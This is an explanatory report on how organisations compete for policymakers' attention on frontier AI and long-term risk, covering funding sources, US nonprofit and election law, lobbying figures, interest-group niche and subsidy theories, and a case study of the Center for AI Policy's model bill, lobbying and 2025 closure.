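# How new organisations position themselves in AI and long-term policy advocacy

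## Who competes for policymakers' attention on AI and the long term

AI policy advocacy is the work that organisations outside government do to shape laws, budgets and official decisions about artificial intelligence. Companies that build or sell AI do a great deal of it, and so do unions, record labels and privacy groups. Since about 2020, newer organisations have joined them with a narrower focus on frontier AI and the catastrophic risks it may carry. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and catastrophic risks are risks of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction. Organisations in a neighbouring field, long-term governance, want policies and institutions that protect people who will live decades or centuries from now. They work on AI along with other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

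All of these organisations want something from the same small number of policymakers. Advocates call a specific request, such as a vote or a signature on a statement, an "ask". To make one, they first need access, which is the ability to get time with a decision-maker or that person's staff, though access does not imply influence. An organisation's position is the combination of policy demand, expertise, audience and route of access that distinguishes it from others in its field. A newcomer has to find a position after better-known groups have taken the obvious ones.

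The subject is no longer as obscure as it was when many of the newer groups began. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic, with a warning of existential risk, went viral that month, and that the company's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month.

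### Kinds of organisation and who pays for them

The table sorts the field by what each kind of organisation mainly does. Many organisations do more than one of these things.

| Kind | Main activity | Current examples | Main money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | Lobby for their own or their members' commercial interests | OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia; TechNet, NetChoice | Company revenue; members' dues |
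| Research institutes | Publish analysis and brief officials | Centre for the Governance of AI; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; AVERI | Foundations and individual donors, many with ties to effective altruism |
| Placement programmes | Put technical experts into government offices | Horizon Institute for Public Service; TechCongress | Foundations |
| Lobbying groups | Press legislators to pass, amend or block bills | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Encode; Alliance for Secure AI Action | Foundations and private donors, some of them unnamed |
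| Mass campaigns | Get citizens to write, sign or protest, often alongside direct briefings | ControlAI; PauseAI | Individual donors, large and small |
| Election committees | Spend money to elect or defeat candidates | Leading the Future; Public First | AI companies, their executives and investors |
| Long-term governance institutes | Advise governments and international bodies on extreme and distant risks | Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Foundations, many with ties to effective altruism |

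Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, funded many early AI policy groups. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Another is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Much of the non-commercial field therefore depends on a handful of people for the money to pay its staff.

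Other maps of the field include more kinds of organisation. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, an online map still in beta, has twelve categories, including labour and civil society, groups concerned with ethics and bias, journalists, and philanthropies such as the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Arnold Ventures. This wider view is a useful corrective because legislators deal with many AI issues besides safety. Music groups, for example, lobby on copyright, which competes with extinction risk for the same staff members' time. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid more to registered lobbyists than Anthropic or Apple did, according to Bloomberg Government.

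### US legal forms

American tax and election law determines much of what these groups can do. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can receive tax-deductible donations, but it may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support candidates. Under an optional fixed test, a charity may devote up to a fifth of its first $500,000 in annual spending to lobbying, and a declining share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Lobbying in this sense means taking a side on legislation. Publishing research or explaining a technology to congressional staff generally does not count, so a research institute can regularly brief congressional staff and remain a charity.

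A 501(c)(4) is a non-profit that may lobby without limit and do some electoral work. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it usually doesn't have to name them. Many advocacy groups run both a 501(c)(4) and a 501(c)(3) charity, with overlapping staff and separate accounts, so that foundations can fund the research and other donors can fund the lobbying.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must disclose its donors, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the public may learn only that group's name. Campaigners call election spending from undisclosed sources "dark money". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of both super PACs and dark money to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. By its count, AI developers, executives and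 investors put more than $180 million into super PACs and dark money groups tied to the industry before the November 2026 midterm elections. That total includes money from donors who want different rules, such as the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How scarce attention is

Congress has 535 voting members. A member of the House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff, who together cover every policy subject. Six technology companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Alphabet paid for 111 of them and Meta for 86. The six companies' total was 307 a quarter earlier, as Fortune (2026) reported. Four years ago, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had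 no federal lobbyists.

Spending on AI lobbying has also grown. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts it at a record $130 million in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year before, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of the Project On Government Oversight. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

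The watchdogs evidently count these sums differently. Issue One's second-quarter figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia add up to about $4.4 million, while POGO reports 23% growth from that quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Not all of the money goes to AI policy, since Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety and Nvidia's on export rules for chips. The companies also disagree with one another about regulation, so the totals indicate the scale of their lobbying but reveal little about what each company will ask for.

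Congress's own work on AI is growing too. Members had introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the 2025–26 Congress by October, according to POGO, which used a list from the American Action Forum, a think tank.

British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, which provide a direct measure of access. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author counted 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters across all departments from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The lead department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, accounted for 314, or about five a week. Industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 in its AI meetings. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

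The two authors have a stake in the result, which they disclose. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a campaign against the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks). Some ControlAI staff founded the group, ControlAI could comment on the draft, and the post recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

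They also acknowledge that Members of Parliament do not publish their own meetings and that there is no record of informal contact, meetings with special advisers or most work by companies' in-house teams, so 530 is a lower bound. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job and is not in itself a sign of undue influence. The ratio is also uncertain because it depends on judgements about which visitors count as industry. A different coder might get seven to one or ten to one, though only a very different classification would bring the ratio close to parity.

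Some legislators have started to ask for help with AI. On 19 November 2026 three members of the House launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members with a shared interest. According to Representative George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus will endorse existing bipartisan bills, convene briefings after AI incidents and connect congressional offices with outside experts. It also gives members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI bills a way to work on the issue. Besides its three co-chairs, the caucus has 26 founding members, seven of whom are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the Republican membership notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.

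The caucus, including its co-chairs, covers 29 of 435 House offices. Joining does not commit members to vote a particular way, but the membership list is useful to a new organisation because it is the first public list of people who have said they want to hear from experts on AI safety.

### The dispute over state laws

Most organisations in this field have had to take a side on federal pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no general AI statute, but states have legislated. California enacted safety rules for developers of frontier models in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Companies that want pre-emption argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow them down and that a national market needs one standard. Opponents reply that states have produced nearly all the binding rules, so a federal law that removed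 them without an equal replacement would leave almost none.

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws came in the spring of 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an older privacy group, has contested every federal move since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

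On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a compromise draft bill, the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). These are the state laws that frontier safety groups care about most. In exchange for the pre-emption, the bill would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

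The bargain pleased few of the people it was meant to win over. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Campaigners against the large technology companies describe the whole effort as an industry project. One such group, Tech Oversight, names Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that want a blanket ban on state AI laws. Tech Oversight is itself a party to the dispute, and its description fits the 2025 attempts better than this draft, which includes audits.

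Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any federal standard in the next Congress will need Democratic votes and, short of a veto override, the signature of a president who in September dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax". Obernolte and Trahan have both joined the new caucus. Groups with contacts in only one party have a harder task than they had in 2025, and for most groups this bears on which policymakers to build relationships with next.

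### Dividing the field: niche theory

Political scientists have long asked how so many interest groups survive side by side, and one answer comes from ecology. Under the rule of competitive exclusion, two species that live on exactly the same limited food cannot coexist for long, so each survives by moving to a different diet or place. The theory holds that interest groups similarly divide up the resources they depend on. A group's niche is the range of issues, funders, members and contacts it depends on, whether or not it shares them with other groups.

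William Browne studied 402 issues in American farm policy around 1990 and found that 92% affected only one commodity, one product or one stage of food production. Most farm groups kept to their own narrow issues and avoided conflict, so a peanut growers' group, for example, could spend decades on peanut quotas without meeting a rival.

For *A Niche Theory of Interest Representation*, Gray and Lowery (1996) surveyed leaders of interest groups in the American states. They found what they call preliminary evidence that exclusive access to members and money may matter more to a group's survival than exclusive access to officials. If this also holds for AI policy, two groups can lobby the same senator for years without harming each other, while two that depend on the same grant-maker compete even if they never meet. Founders tend to conflate survival with influence, but a niche that keeps an organisation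 alive does not necessarily allow it to change a law.

At least one quantitative study has tested the idea. In *Interest Group Survival* (1997), Haider-Markel compared the membership of five national gay and lesbian organisations across the 50 states. He reasoned that young groups in separate niches would not take members from one another, so where one did well the others would too. He found this for four of the five. The exception was an organisation for gay and lesbian parents, whose concerns were so distinct that its membership did not track the others'. He also predicted that the relation would turn negative once the supply of possible members ran out. The evidence is suggestive but not strong, because membership would also correlate positively if some states simply had a more active movement than others, and his controls for income, education and the number of same-sex households capture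 only part of that difference.

The best-known evidence on how much room there is for niches comes from lobbying disclosures. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) used more than 19,000 lobbying reports filed for the second half of 1996 to count the organisations active on each of 137 randomly sampled issues. The median issue had 15 organisations, and eight issues had more than 300. The busiest 5% of issues accounted for over 45% of all the lobbying, and the quieter half accounted for less than 3%. Only one organisation lobbied on each of 23 issues, most of which were substantive, such as how to handle caesium waste.

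A new non-profit has many uncrowded issues to choose from, but groups like it rarely work on them. On the 32 issues with only one or two organisations, Baumgartner and Leech recorded 41 cases of involvement. Businesses and trade associations accounted for 25 of these, state and local governments and similar bodies for ten, and citizen groups and non-profits for one. On the most crowded issues, citizen groups and non-profits had a 9% share. A union lobbyist explained to the researchers that half of his union's lobbying staff had spent more than a year on one trade bill, so the hundreds of other issues that concerned the union had to wait. Firms have the resources to work on both crowded issues and their own private concerns.

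The figures are thirty years old. The disclosure law also leaves out small spenders, protests, media campaigns and most contact with federal agencies, which makes citizen groups look somewhat scarcer than they were. But the skew is too large for these omissions to account for all of it.

Two issues of similar importance can attract very different numbers of lobbyists. Baumgartner and Leech point to imitation as a reason. Lobbyists watch one another, and once an issue seems to be moving, many join because others have. The recent history of AI policy fits this fairly well. A group that began to work on extinction risk in 2022 had almost no competition. In late 2026 the general question of AI safety is a bandwagon, and the less crowded subjects are narrower ones within it, such as the rules for independent audits.

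Specialisation can also be seen as a form of cooperation. In *Niche Activism* (2007), Levitsky objected that scholars of social movements had treated it almost entirely as a way to compete for resources. She had interviewed 31 founders, leaders and staff members from 15 gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organisations in Chicago, which variously litigated, lobbied, protested, ran services or published newspapers. Her interviewees disagreed about priorities, but they thought reform was too complicated for any one organisation and relied on the others to do what they could not. Levitsky argued that this division of labour helped unite the organisations into a movement.

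Interviews are good evidence of how activists understand their work but weaker evidence of how money moved between their organisations. Levitsky also chose organisations that were well known for a speciality, so the interviews left out groups that had lost out and closed. Organisations can both cooperate and compete, as when a litigator and a protest group need each other's work but apply to the same foundation. Cooperation also requires a common cause. Groups that want to stop superintelligence and groups that want audits for frontier models may regard each other as partners or as obstacles, and they have sometimes discovered which only in public debate over pre-emption.

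### Helping friends: lobbying as a subsidy

Niche theory explains how groups survive, but not what happens when they meet policymakers. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, start from facts that don't fit the popular and scholarly views of lobbying as buying votes or changing minds. Studies going back to 1963 have found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying were persuasion or purchase. The apparent price of a vote is also odd. In one careful study of farm bills, a vote seemed to cost $180 in extra campaign contributions in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Legislators also readily see think tanks and public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer.

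They propose instead that lobbying is a legislative subsidy, a gift of information, drafting and labour to a legislator who already shares the lobbyist's goal. The theory assumes that legislators must work on a bill to influence it, by writing amendments or winning over colleagues. Legislators care about several issues, some more than others, but their offices have limited hours, so time spent on one issue is taken from the rest. Lobbyists specialise in a single issue and have time and knowledge to spare on it. They can therefore relieve the shortage of effort without changing the legislator's opinions.

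In a hypothetical example, two legislators favour AI safety rules, and each has 100 hours of effort a month. The first, a strong ally, spends 40 hours on AI, and the second spends 10. A lobbyist offers each of them finished work on AI, such as a speech and a briefing note, that would have taken them 10 hours. Each legislator now effectively has 110 hours and, if their priorities have not changed, divides them in the same proportions as before.

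| | Strong ally | Weak ally |
|---|---|---|
| Own hours on AI before the help | 40 | 10 |
| Hours of help from the lobbyist | 10 | 10 |
| Own hours on AI after the help | 34 | 1 |
| Total work on AI after the help | 44 | 11 |
| Gain for the issue | 4 | 1 |

The weak ally accepts the help and moves nine of her hours to other subjects. The same help advances the issue four times as much in the strong ally's office. In Hall and Deardorff's algebra, the gain per hour of such a "simple grant" equals A₀/I₀, the share of effort the legislator already gave to the issue.

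They think that real lobbying is more like a matching grant, where the help grows with the legislator's own effort. An idea for an amendment achieves little until the legislator has an assistant drop other work to pursue it. Because matching increases what each hour of the legislator's effort achieves on the issue, it draws in hours from other issues. The gain per hour of the lobbyist's time then becomes A₀/I₀ + rσO₀/I₀. Here O₀/I₀ is the share that went to other issues, r is the progress an hour produces on the lobbyist's issue, and σ measures how readily the legislator trades progress on one issue for progress on another.

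The two scholars do not dwell on one consequence of this formula. With r fixed at 1 and σ at 0.5, an hour of matched help yields 0.7 in the strong ally's office and 0.55 in the weak ally's. With σ at 1, both yield exactly 1, and with σ at 2, the weak ally yields more, at 1.9 against 1.6. The advice to concentrate on one's strongest allies thus holds firmly for finished work handed over, but less firmly for joint projects, where an hour may yield more with a flexible newcomer to the cause. A strong ally will still use more hours of help in total.

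Under either version, a group has no reason to help an opponent, who would waste its material or use it against the group. Hall and Deardorff therefore predict that lobbyists will work with friends far more than with opponents, favour friends whose offices get results, such as committee leaders, and seldom approach the uncommitted. As an exception, they say it is worth trying to change a legislator's mind when a public vote is near, its outcome is in doubt and the legislator has only a weak preference. Public campaigns can also change minds by showing legislators that voters care. ControlAI departs from the main prediction by briefing hundreds of legislators who have never thought about extinction risk.

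The theory explains known lobbying habits well, but the article contains no new data, and lobbyists would also mostly lobby their friends if friends were simply the legislators willing to talk to them. Hall and Deardorff wrote four years before *Citizens United*, and they played down campaign money partly because the typical contribution from a political action committee was well under $1,000. The nine-figure sums of 2026 may well scare a legislator into dropping a position that a $500 cheque would never have affected.

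The theory is partly encouraging for small organisations. They do not need to buy access, because sympathetic offices that are short of time have their own reasons to ask for help. But a group with 100 analysts can give its allies more help than a group with three. Hall and Deardorff note that lobbying can therefore tilt the work of Congress towards wealthy interests without any legislator acting corruptly.

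### Competing for a politician's time

In Hall and Deardorff's account, legislators gladly give access to people they agree with. The economist Christopher Cotton, in *Competing for Attention* (2016), treats access as scarce. In his model, a politician has more proposals than time to study them, so he chooses which ones to learn about before deciding which to adopt. He gives access to the groups that contribute most.

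Under the model's assumptions, letting groups pay for meetings through political contributions need not lead to bad policy. A hearing is worth most to a group whose proposal will stand up to scrutiny, because a group with a weak case gains little by paying for a meeting that exposes it. The politician can then infer something about the quality of a proposal from the size of the contribution, before anyone has read the proposal.

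The argument assumes that groups can afford to contribute roughly what a hearing is worth to them. When one side has Alphabet's budget and the other depends on a short-term grant, a large contribution mostly shows how much money the contributor has. Groups without money can try to get attention with a letter from a Nobel laureate or a thousand emails from constituents. These take effort to produce and, like a contribution, give a busy politician reason to think a subject may deserve half an hour.

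The two models fit different policymakers. A legislator with a settled interest in AI and an overworked assistant is close to the one Hall and Deardorff describe, and a caucus that advertises for experts is closer still. A cabinet minister, who can't meet every company that asks, is closer to Cotton's politician. The British figures are at least consistent with that division. Companies concentrated on ministers and senior officials, while ControlAI, with about three people on the work, went to backbenchers and peers.

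## Center for AI Policy: lobbying Congress for a strict law

The Center for AI Policy was a small Washington lobbying group that asked Congress for compulsory safety rules on frontier AI. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and it stopped work two years later because it could no longer pay its staff. Most of the evidence of its influence comes from two people who worked there, both of whom wanted donors to give more to advocacy. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote *Please Donate to CAIP* in May 2025 as a last appeal for money. Tristan Williams, a research fellow, wrote a more self-critical post-mortem, *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025).

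### From launch to closure

The founders believed that public alarm about AI had briefly made legislation possible. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring* (2023), they wrote that they wanted to pass a meaningful law while the chance lasted and would tell policymakers openly that extinction risk was their reason. They thought governments would probably have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years and should therefore be ready to shut projects down. Thomas Larsen led the team, with Green-Lowe as legislative director. Private donors and a grant programme called Lightspeed Grants provided the first funding.

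The Center made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the volunteer team soon left. Larsen left in the spring of 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that the Center could become powerful enough in the short time he thought remained before superintelligence. Green-Lowe took over as director while still writing the model bill, hiring staff and, until October 2024, applying for every grant himself. The team reached its full size of ten only in January 2025 and averaged about six full-time staff over the Center's existence. Two lobbyists covered both chambers of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

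Money had seemed easy to raise in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that he needed 80 hours to find a new employee but only one hour to raise that person's salary for a year. He set the size of the team on that basis. In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 in cash and needed $133,000 a month, over 90% of it for staff. Its appeal for donations did not raise enough, and in June Green-Lowe reported that the Center had stopped operating, although the legal entity and the website would remain.

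### A demand between moderate bills and a ban

Green-Lowe believed that no other organisation combined the Center's four main features: 501(c)(4) status, a focus on Congress, a public demand for mandatory rules on American AI developers, and a grassroots network. In his view, each made the others more useful. A 501(c)(4) can tell a legislator exactly which bill to pass. Congress can overrule large companies and state legislatures. It also rarely repeals its own laws, whereas President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not last beyond his presidency. Voluntary standards fail as soon as one developer ignores them. Congressional offices tend to ignore a group that can't say which part of the public it represents.

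He sought a stricter law than moderate bills such as funding for voluntary standards, and left those bills largely to Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. But he stopped short of calling for a ban on superintelligence research because, in his experience, mentioning one quickly ended meetings.

The grassroots network was the least developed of the four features. The Center held its first in-person grassroots event in February 2025, twenty months after its launch. By May it had contacts at 25 colleges and was trying to recruit volunteers through national associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. Green-Lowe hoped to bring hundreds of people to Washington that autumn. So when the Center closed, its claim to represent the public rested mainly on students who already worked on AI safety.

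The focus on Congress also had a drawback. Congress passed no binding safety rules for frontier models during the Center's two years, while California and New York both enacted such rules within seven months of its closure. Green-Lowe had warned that Congress might override state laws, and the attempts to do so in 2025 and 2026 show that his concern was justified. But the state laws also gave federal legislators something to bargain over, which the Center's two years of lobbying had not done.

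### The model bill

In April 2024 the Center published the Responsible AI Act, a model bill (a complete draft law for legislators to adopt or adapt). Members of Congress had produced little of comparable scope. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had issued a one-page framework in September 2023. Four other senators, led by Mitt Romney, published a two-page proposal in April 2024 and turned it into a bill that December, but the bill dealt only with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction.

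| Part of the model bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Private audits | Oblige developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to undergo audits of catastrophic risk |
| Federal office | Create a small office with special hiring powers to check the audits and block a model's deployment if they fall short |
| Liability | Let courts hold developers, plug-in makers and users jointly liable for a catastrophe; let the federal government sue over major security risks; let groups sue if they have lost at least $1 billion |
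| Hardware | Set security and customer-identification rules for the largest data centres; make wholesalers report if they sell 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter |
| Emergency powers | Let the government act at once if an AI system is causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control |
| Analysis | Set up an office to follow trends in AI and advise the rest of government |

The audits and the office were meant to work together. When a developer hires evaluators voluntarily, it can give them a prototype instead of the final model, or too little time, and they cannot require better access. Under the bill, an auditor could report a lack of access and the office could then delay the release, which would give the developer a commercial reason to cooperate.

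Liability was meant to cover dangers that a regulator might never discover, since a company usually knows more about its own systems. Joint liability would also stop a developer from passing the blame to a small business partner that could not pay damages.

The bill's hardware rules were also meant to give the government the means to halt some kinds of AI development, though the Center did not ask for a pause. The government has no list of the country's data centres, and Green-Lowe thought that without the rules it would need at least several months to find the chips and hire people who understood them.

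After the Republicans took control of Congress and the White House, the Center rewrote the bill. The April 2025 edition relied less on bureaucracy and administrative law and moved much of the work from government to private auditors, but a federal office still made the final decision. Green-Lowe still referred to a developer's "permit to deploy", and Williams called the scheme a licensing regime. Republicans who objected to federal licences for AI therefore had much the same reason to object to the new edition.

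The Center was also slow to estimate what its bill would cost government and business, something any congressional office might ask about a new regulatory scheme. It finished a full estimate only in its last normal week, more than a year after the bill's first edition, according to the Center's *AI Policy Weekly #77* (2025).

### Getting into offices

The Center aimed to hold a half-hour meeting about once a quarter with most of the staff who handled AI in the House and Senate, but it seems to have met that often with a smaller group. Williams wrote that it counted 406 congressional meetings in all, the vast majority in its second year. Even if all of them had taken place that year, there would have been only about 100 a quarter for 535 offices and the committees. Green-Lowe also estimated that a typical staff member with several subjects to cover has only 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI,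 so a single meeting would take all of it. Quarterly meetings were realistic only in offices already interested in AI, which lobbyists would visit anyway under Hall and Deardorff's theory. Even so, many staff had never heard anyone explain calmly why AI might cause a catastrophe.

To meet other staff, the Center held panels on subjects they already followed, such as AI in music, education or national security, and invited speakers who disagreed with one another. Eight of these briefings reached more than 150 staff. Staff and AI researchers also met less formally at happy hours.

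Press coverage of the Center made staff more willing to meet its lobbyists. When the Trump administration was reportedly planning cuts at the federal AI Safety Institute, for example, Fortune (2025) quoted Green-Lowe alongside the chief executive of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a much older group.

Congressional staff often asked what other groups thought of a proposal because they did not want to work on a bill that could not pass. The Center therefore kept in touch with the record industry, open-source developers and AI ethics groups, even when it disagreed with them. An accurate report of a rival's position is a small legislative subsidy because it saves staff some work.

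At the February 2025 grassroots event, 14 university teams demonstrated AI risks to staff in the Rayburn House Office Building. Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. In its press release, *Leading Research Institutions Showcase Real-Time AI Threats* (2025), the Center for AI Policy described the teams as America's leading AI research institutions and itself as a "nonpartisan research organization". Both descriptions seem odd for a group that lobbies openly with the support of student volunteers.

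### Outputs and outcomes

Besides the 406 meetings, the Center held 20 events and appeared in 46 pieces of independent media coverage. It also produced 122 blog posts, 70 newsletters, 16 podcast episodes, 14 research papers and 13 filings to government agencies. This is a lot of work for about six people, but it is weaker evidence of influence because, as Green-Lowe acknowledged, congressional staff may meet an advocate out of politeness. As evidence of influence, he pointed instead to repeated meetings with senior staff and to offices that asked the Center for advice.

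The best evidence of the Center's influence is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The edits included wider powers for a safety office and protection for its officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe did not name the offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. Most bills fail in any Congress, so their failure is weak evidence of the quality of the Center's help.

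The Center also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe saw this as a sign that other advocates had neglected an important bill, but a single endorsement from a small new group gave the bill's sponsors little outside support.

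The Center endorsed two congressional candidates who had pledged to promote AI safety. One, Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later wrote to AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that echoed the Center's candidate questionnaire. In 2025, several congressional offices invited the Center to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills. It submitted fifteen proposals but closed before it could see them through.

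Green-Lowe also credited the Center with shifting press coverage from suspicion of AI safety groups' billionaire donors to more interest in the groups' proposals. A reviewer of Williams's post-mortem suggested another cause: journalists had come to see that industry had more power over AI policy than the safety groups did, and had turned their attention to industry. Williams found this fairly convincing.

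### Why donors declined

Green-Lowe named eight donors and funds that had turned the Center down, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and wrote that none had offered a specific criticism. This is somewhat unfair to Open Philanthropy. In its final email, which Green-Lowe later published, its grant-maker praised the Center's policy thinking but doubted its political aptitude, and found its lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. The grant-maker added that money for 501(c)(4) groups was scarce and that several good ones now competed for it.

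That last reason supports Gray and Lowery's suggestion that groups compete most seriously over their sources of support. The Center had little reason to fight Americans for Responsible Innovation over policy, because it had left the moderate bills to that group. But its different policy demand did not give it a separate source of money. Both groups applied to Open Philanthropy, which gave Americans for Responsible Innovation large grants and the Center nothing.

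Another reason was the difficulty of valuing an ambitious bill. One major donor told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good a law would do and how close it had come to passing. He replied that the Center's proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do far more good if they did. A strict bill scores close to zero on this test until it has a sponsor, and Green-Lowe's list of achievements included no sponsor. He expected strong legislation to become possible only after a mass movement or a disaster. Such a bill may be worth preparing, but a donor has almost no basis for estimating its chance of success.

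A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the Center mixed up unreliable AI with AI that might deceive and kill people, and that it would sacrifice honesty for influence. In reply, Green-Lowe cited recent articles in which the Center had openly discussed extinction. A panel on AI and music helped the Center meet congressional staff, but a donor who cared only about extinction could see it as a loss of focus.

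Some people who read the appeal treated the refusals as evidence against the Center, because professional funders have private information, seldom publish criticism of a group they reject, and had all reached the same conclusion. That reasoning is sensible for a donor who knows nothing else, but the eight refusals were probably not independent judgements. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the Center earlier, admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington said. If several funders consulted the same few people, one person's poor opinion could have lost the Center most of its potential funding.

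Some sympathisers suspected less admirable motives, such as donors' investments in AI companies or fear of hostile press coverage. The person who suggested investments was unsure, and noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the Center.

### Advocates or researchers

Green-Lowe set out his wider complaint in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He argued that the field had about three researchers for every advocate and should have the reverse. He used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to 3.1 to one.

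His main argument was about staffing. He reasoned that only government can bind AI companies, and that advocates try to move government directly, whereas much research helps only if somebody turns it into a proposal and somebody else promotes it. Research is therefore worth more when more people are doing that work.

Suppose a field has N people, of whom A are advocates and R are researchers, and each researcher raises every advocate's output by a fraction g. Total output is then A(1 + gR), which is highest when A = N/2 + 1/(2g), or when everyone is an advocate if that figure exceeds N. So advocates should outnumber researchers whatever the value of g. Three researchers per advocate would be right only if research had steeply rising returns, for instance if output were proportional to AR³.

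The conclusion depends on the premise that research works only through advocates. Research institutes also brief officials directly, and a count of job titles doesn't include this work. Green-Lowe tried to allow for it by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. That still left about 180 researchers to 65 advocates. Williams thought the true ratio was closer to five to one, but admitted that the boundary is blurred at places like the RAND Corporation, whose researchers work with policymakers.

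Definitions of advocacy also differ. In a discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the fourth post in the series, Green-Lowe included lawsuits, boycotts and campaigns to change company charters or voluntary standards. Williams used a narrower definition, close to lobbying, and guessed that advocacy in this sense received about 2.5% of all spending on AI safety, or some $20 million a year, with a 90% confidence range of 1% to 15%.

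Green-Lowe sent drafts of his last two posts to the five largest funders. Several sent factual corrections, but by his account none answered his main argument. He suspected that they favoured research because they employed about four people with a research background for each expert in political advocacy. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation between the backgrounds of the funders' staff and what the funders support.

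There are better arguments for the funders' caution. A failed research project mostly wastes money, while a clumsy lobbyist can turn an issue into a partisan one or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades. Williams accepted that these risks justified a higher standard for advocacy, but not one as high as funders applied. He thought that making a law expire unless renewed by a deadline could reduce the danger of a bad one lasting.

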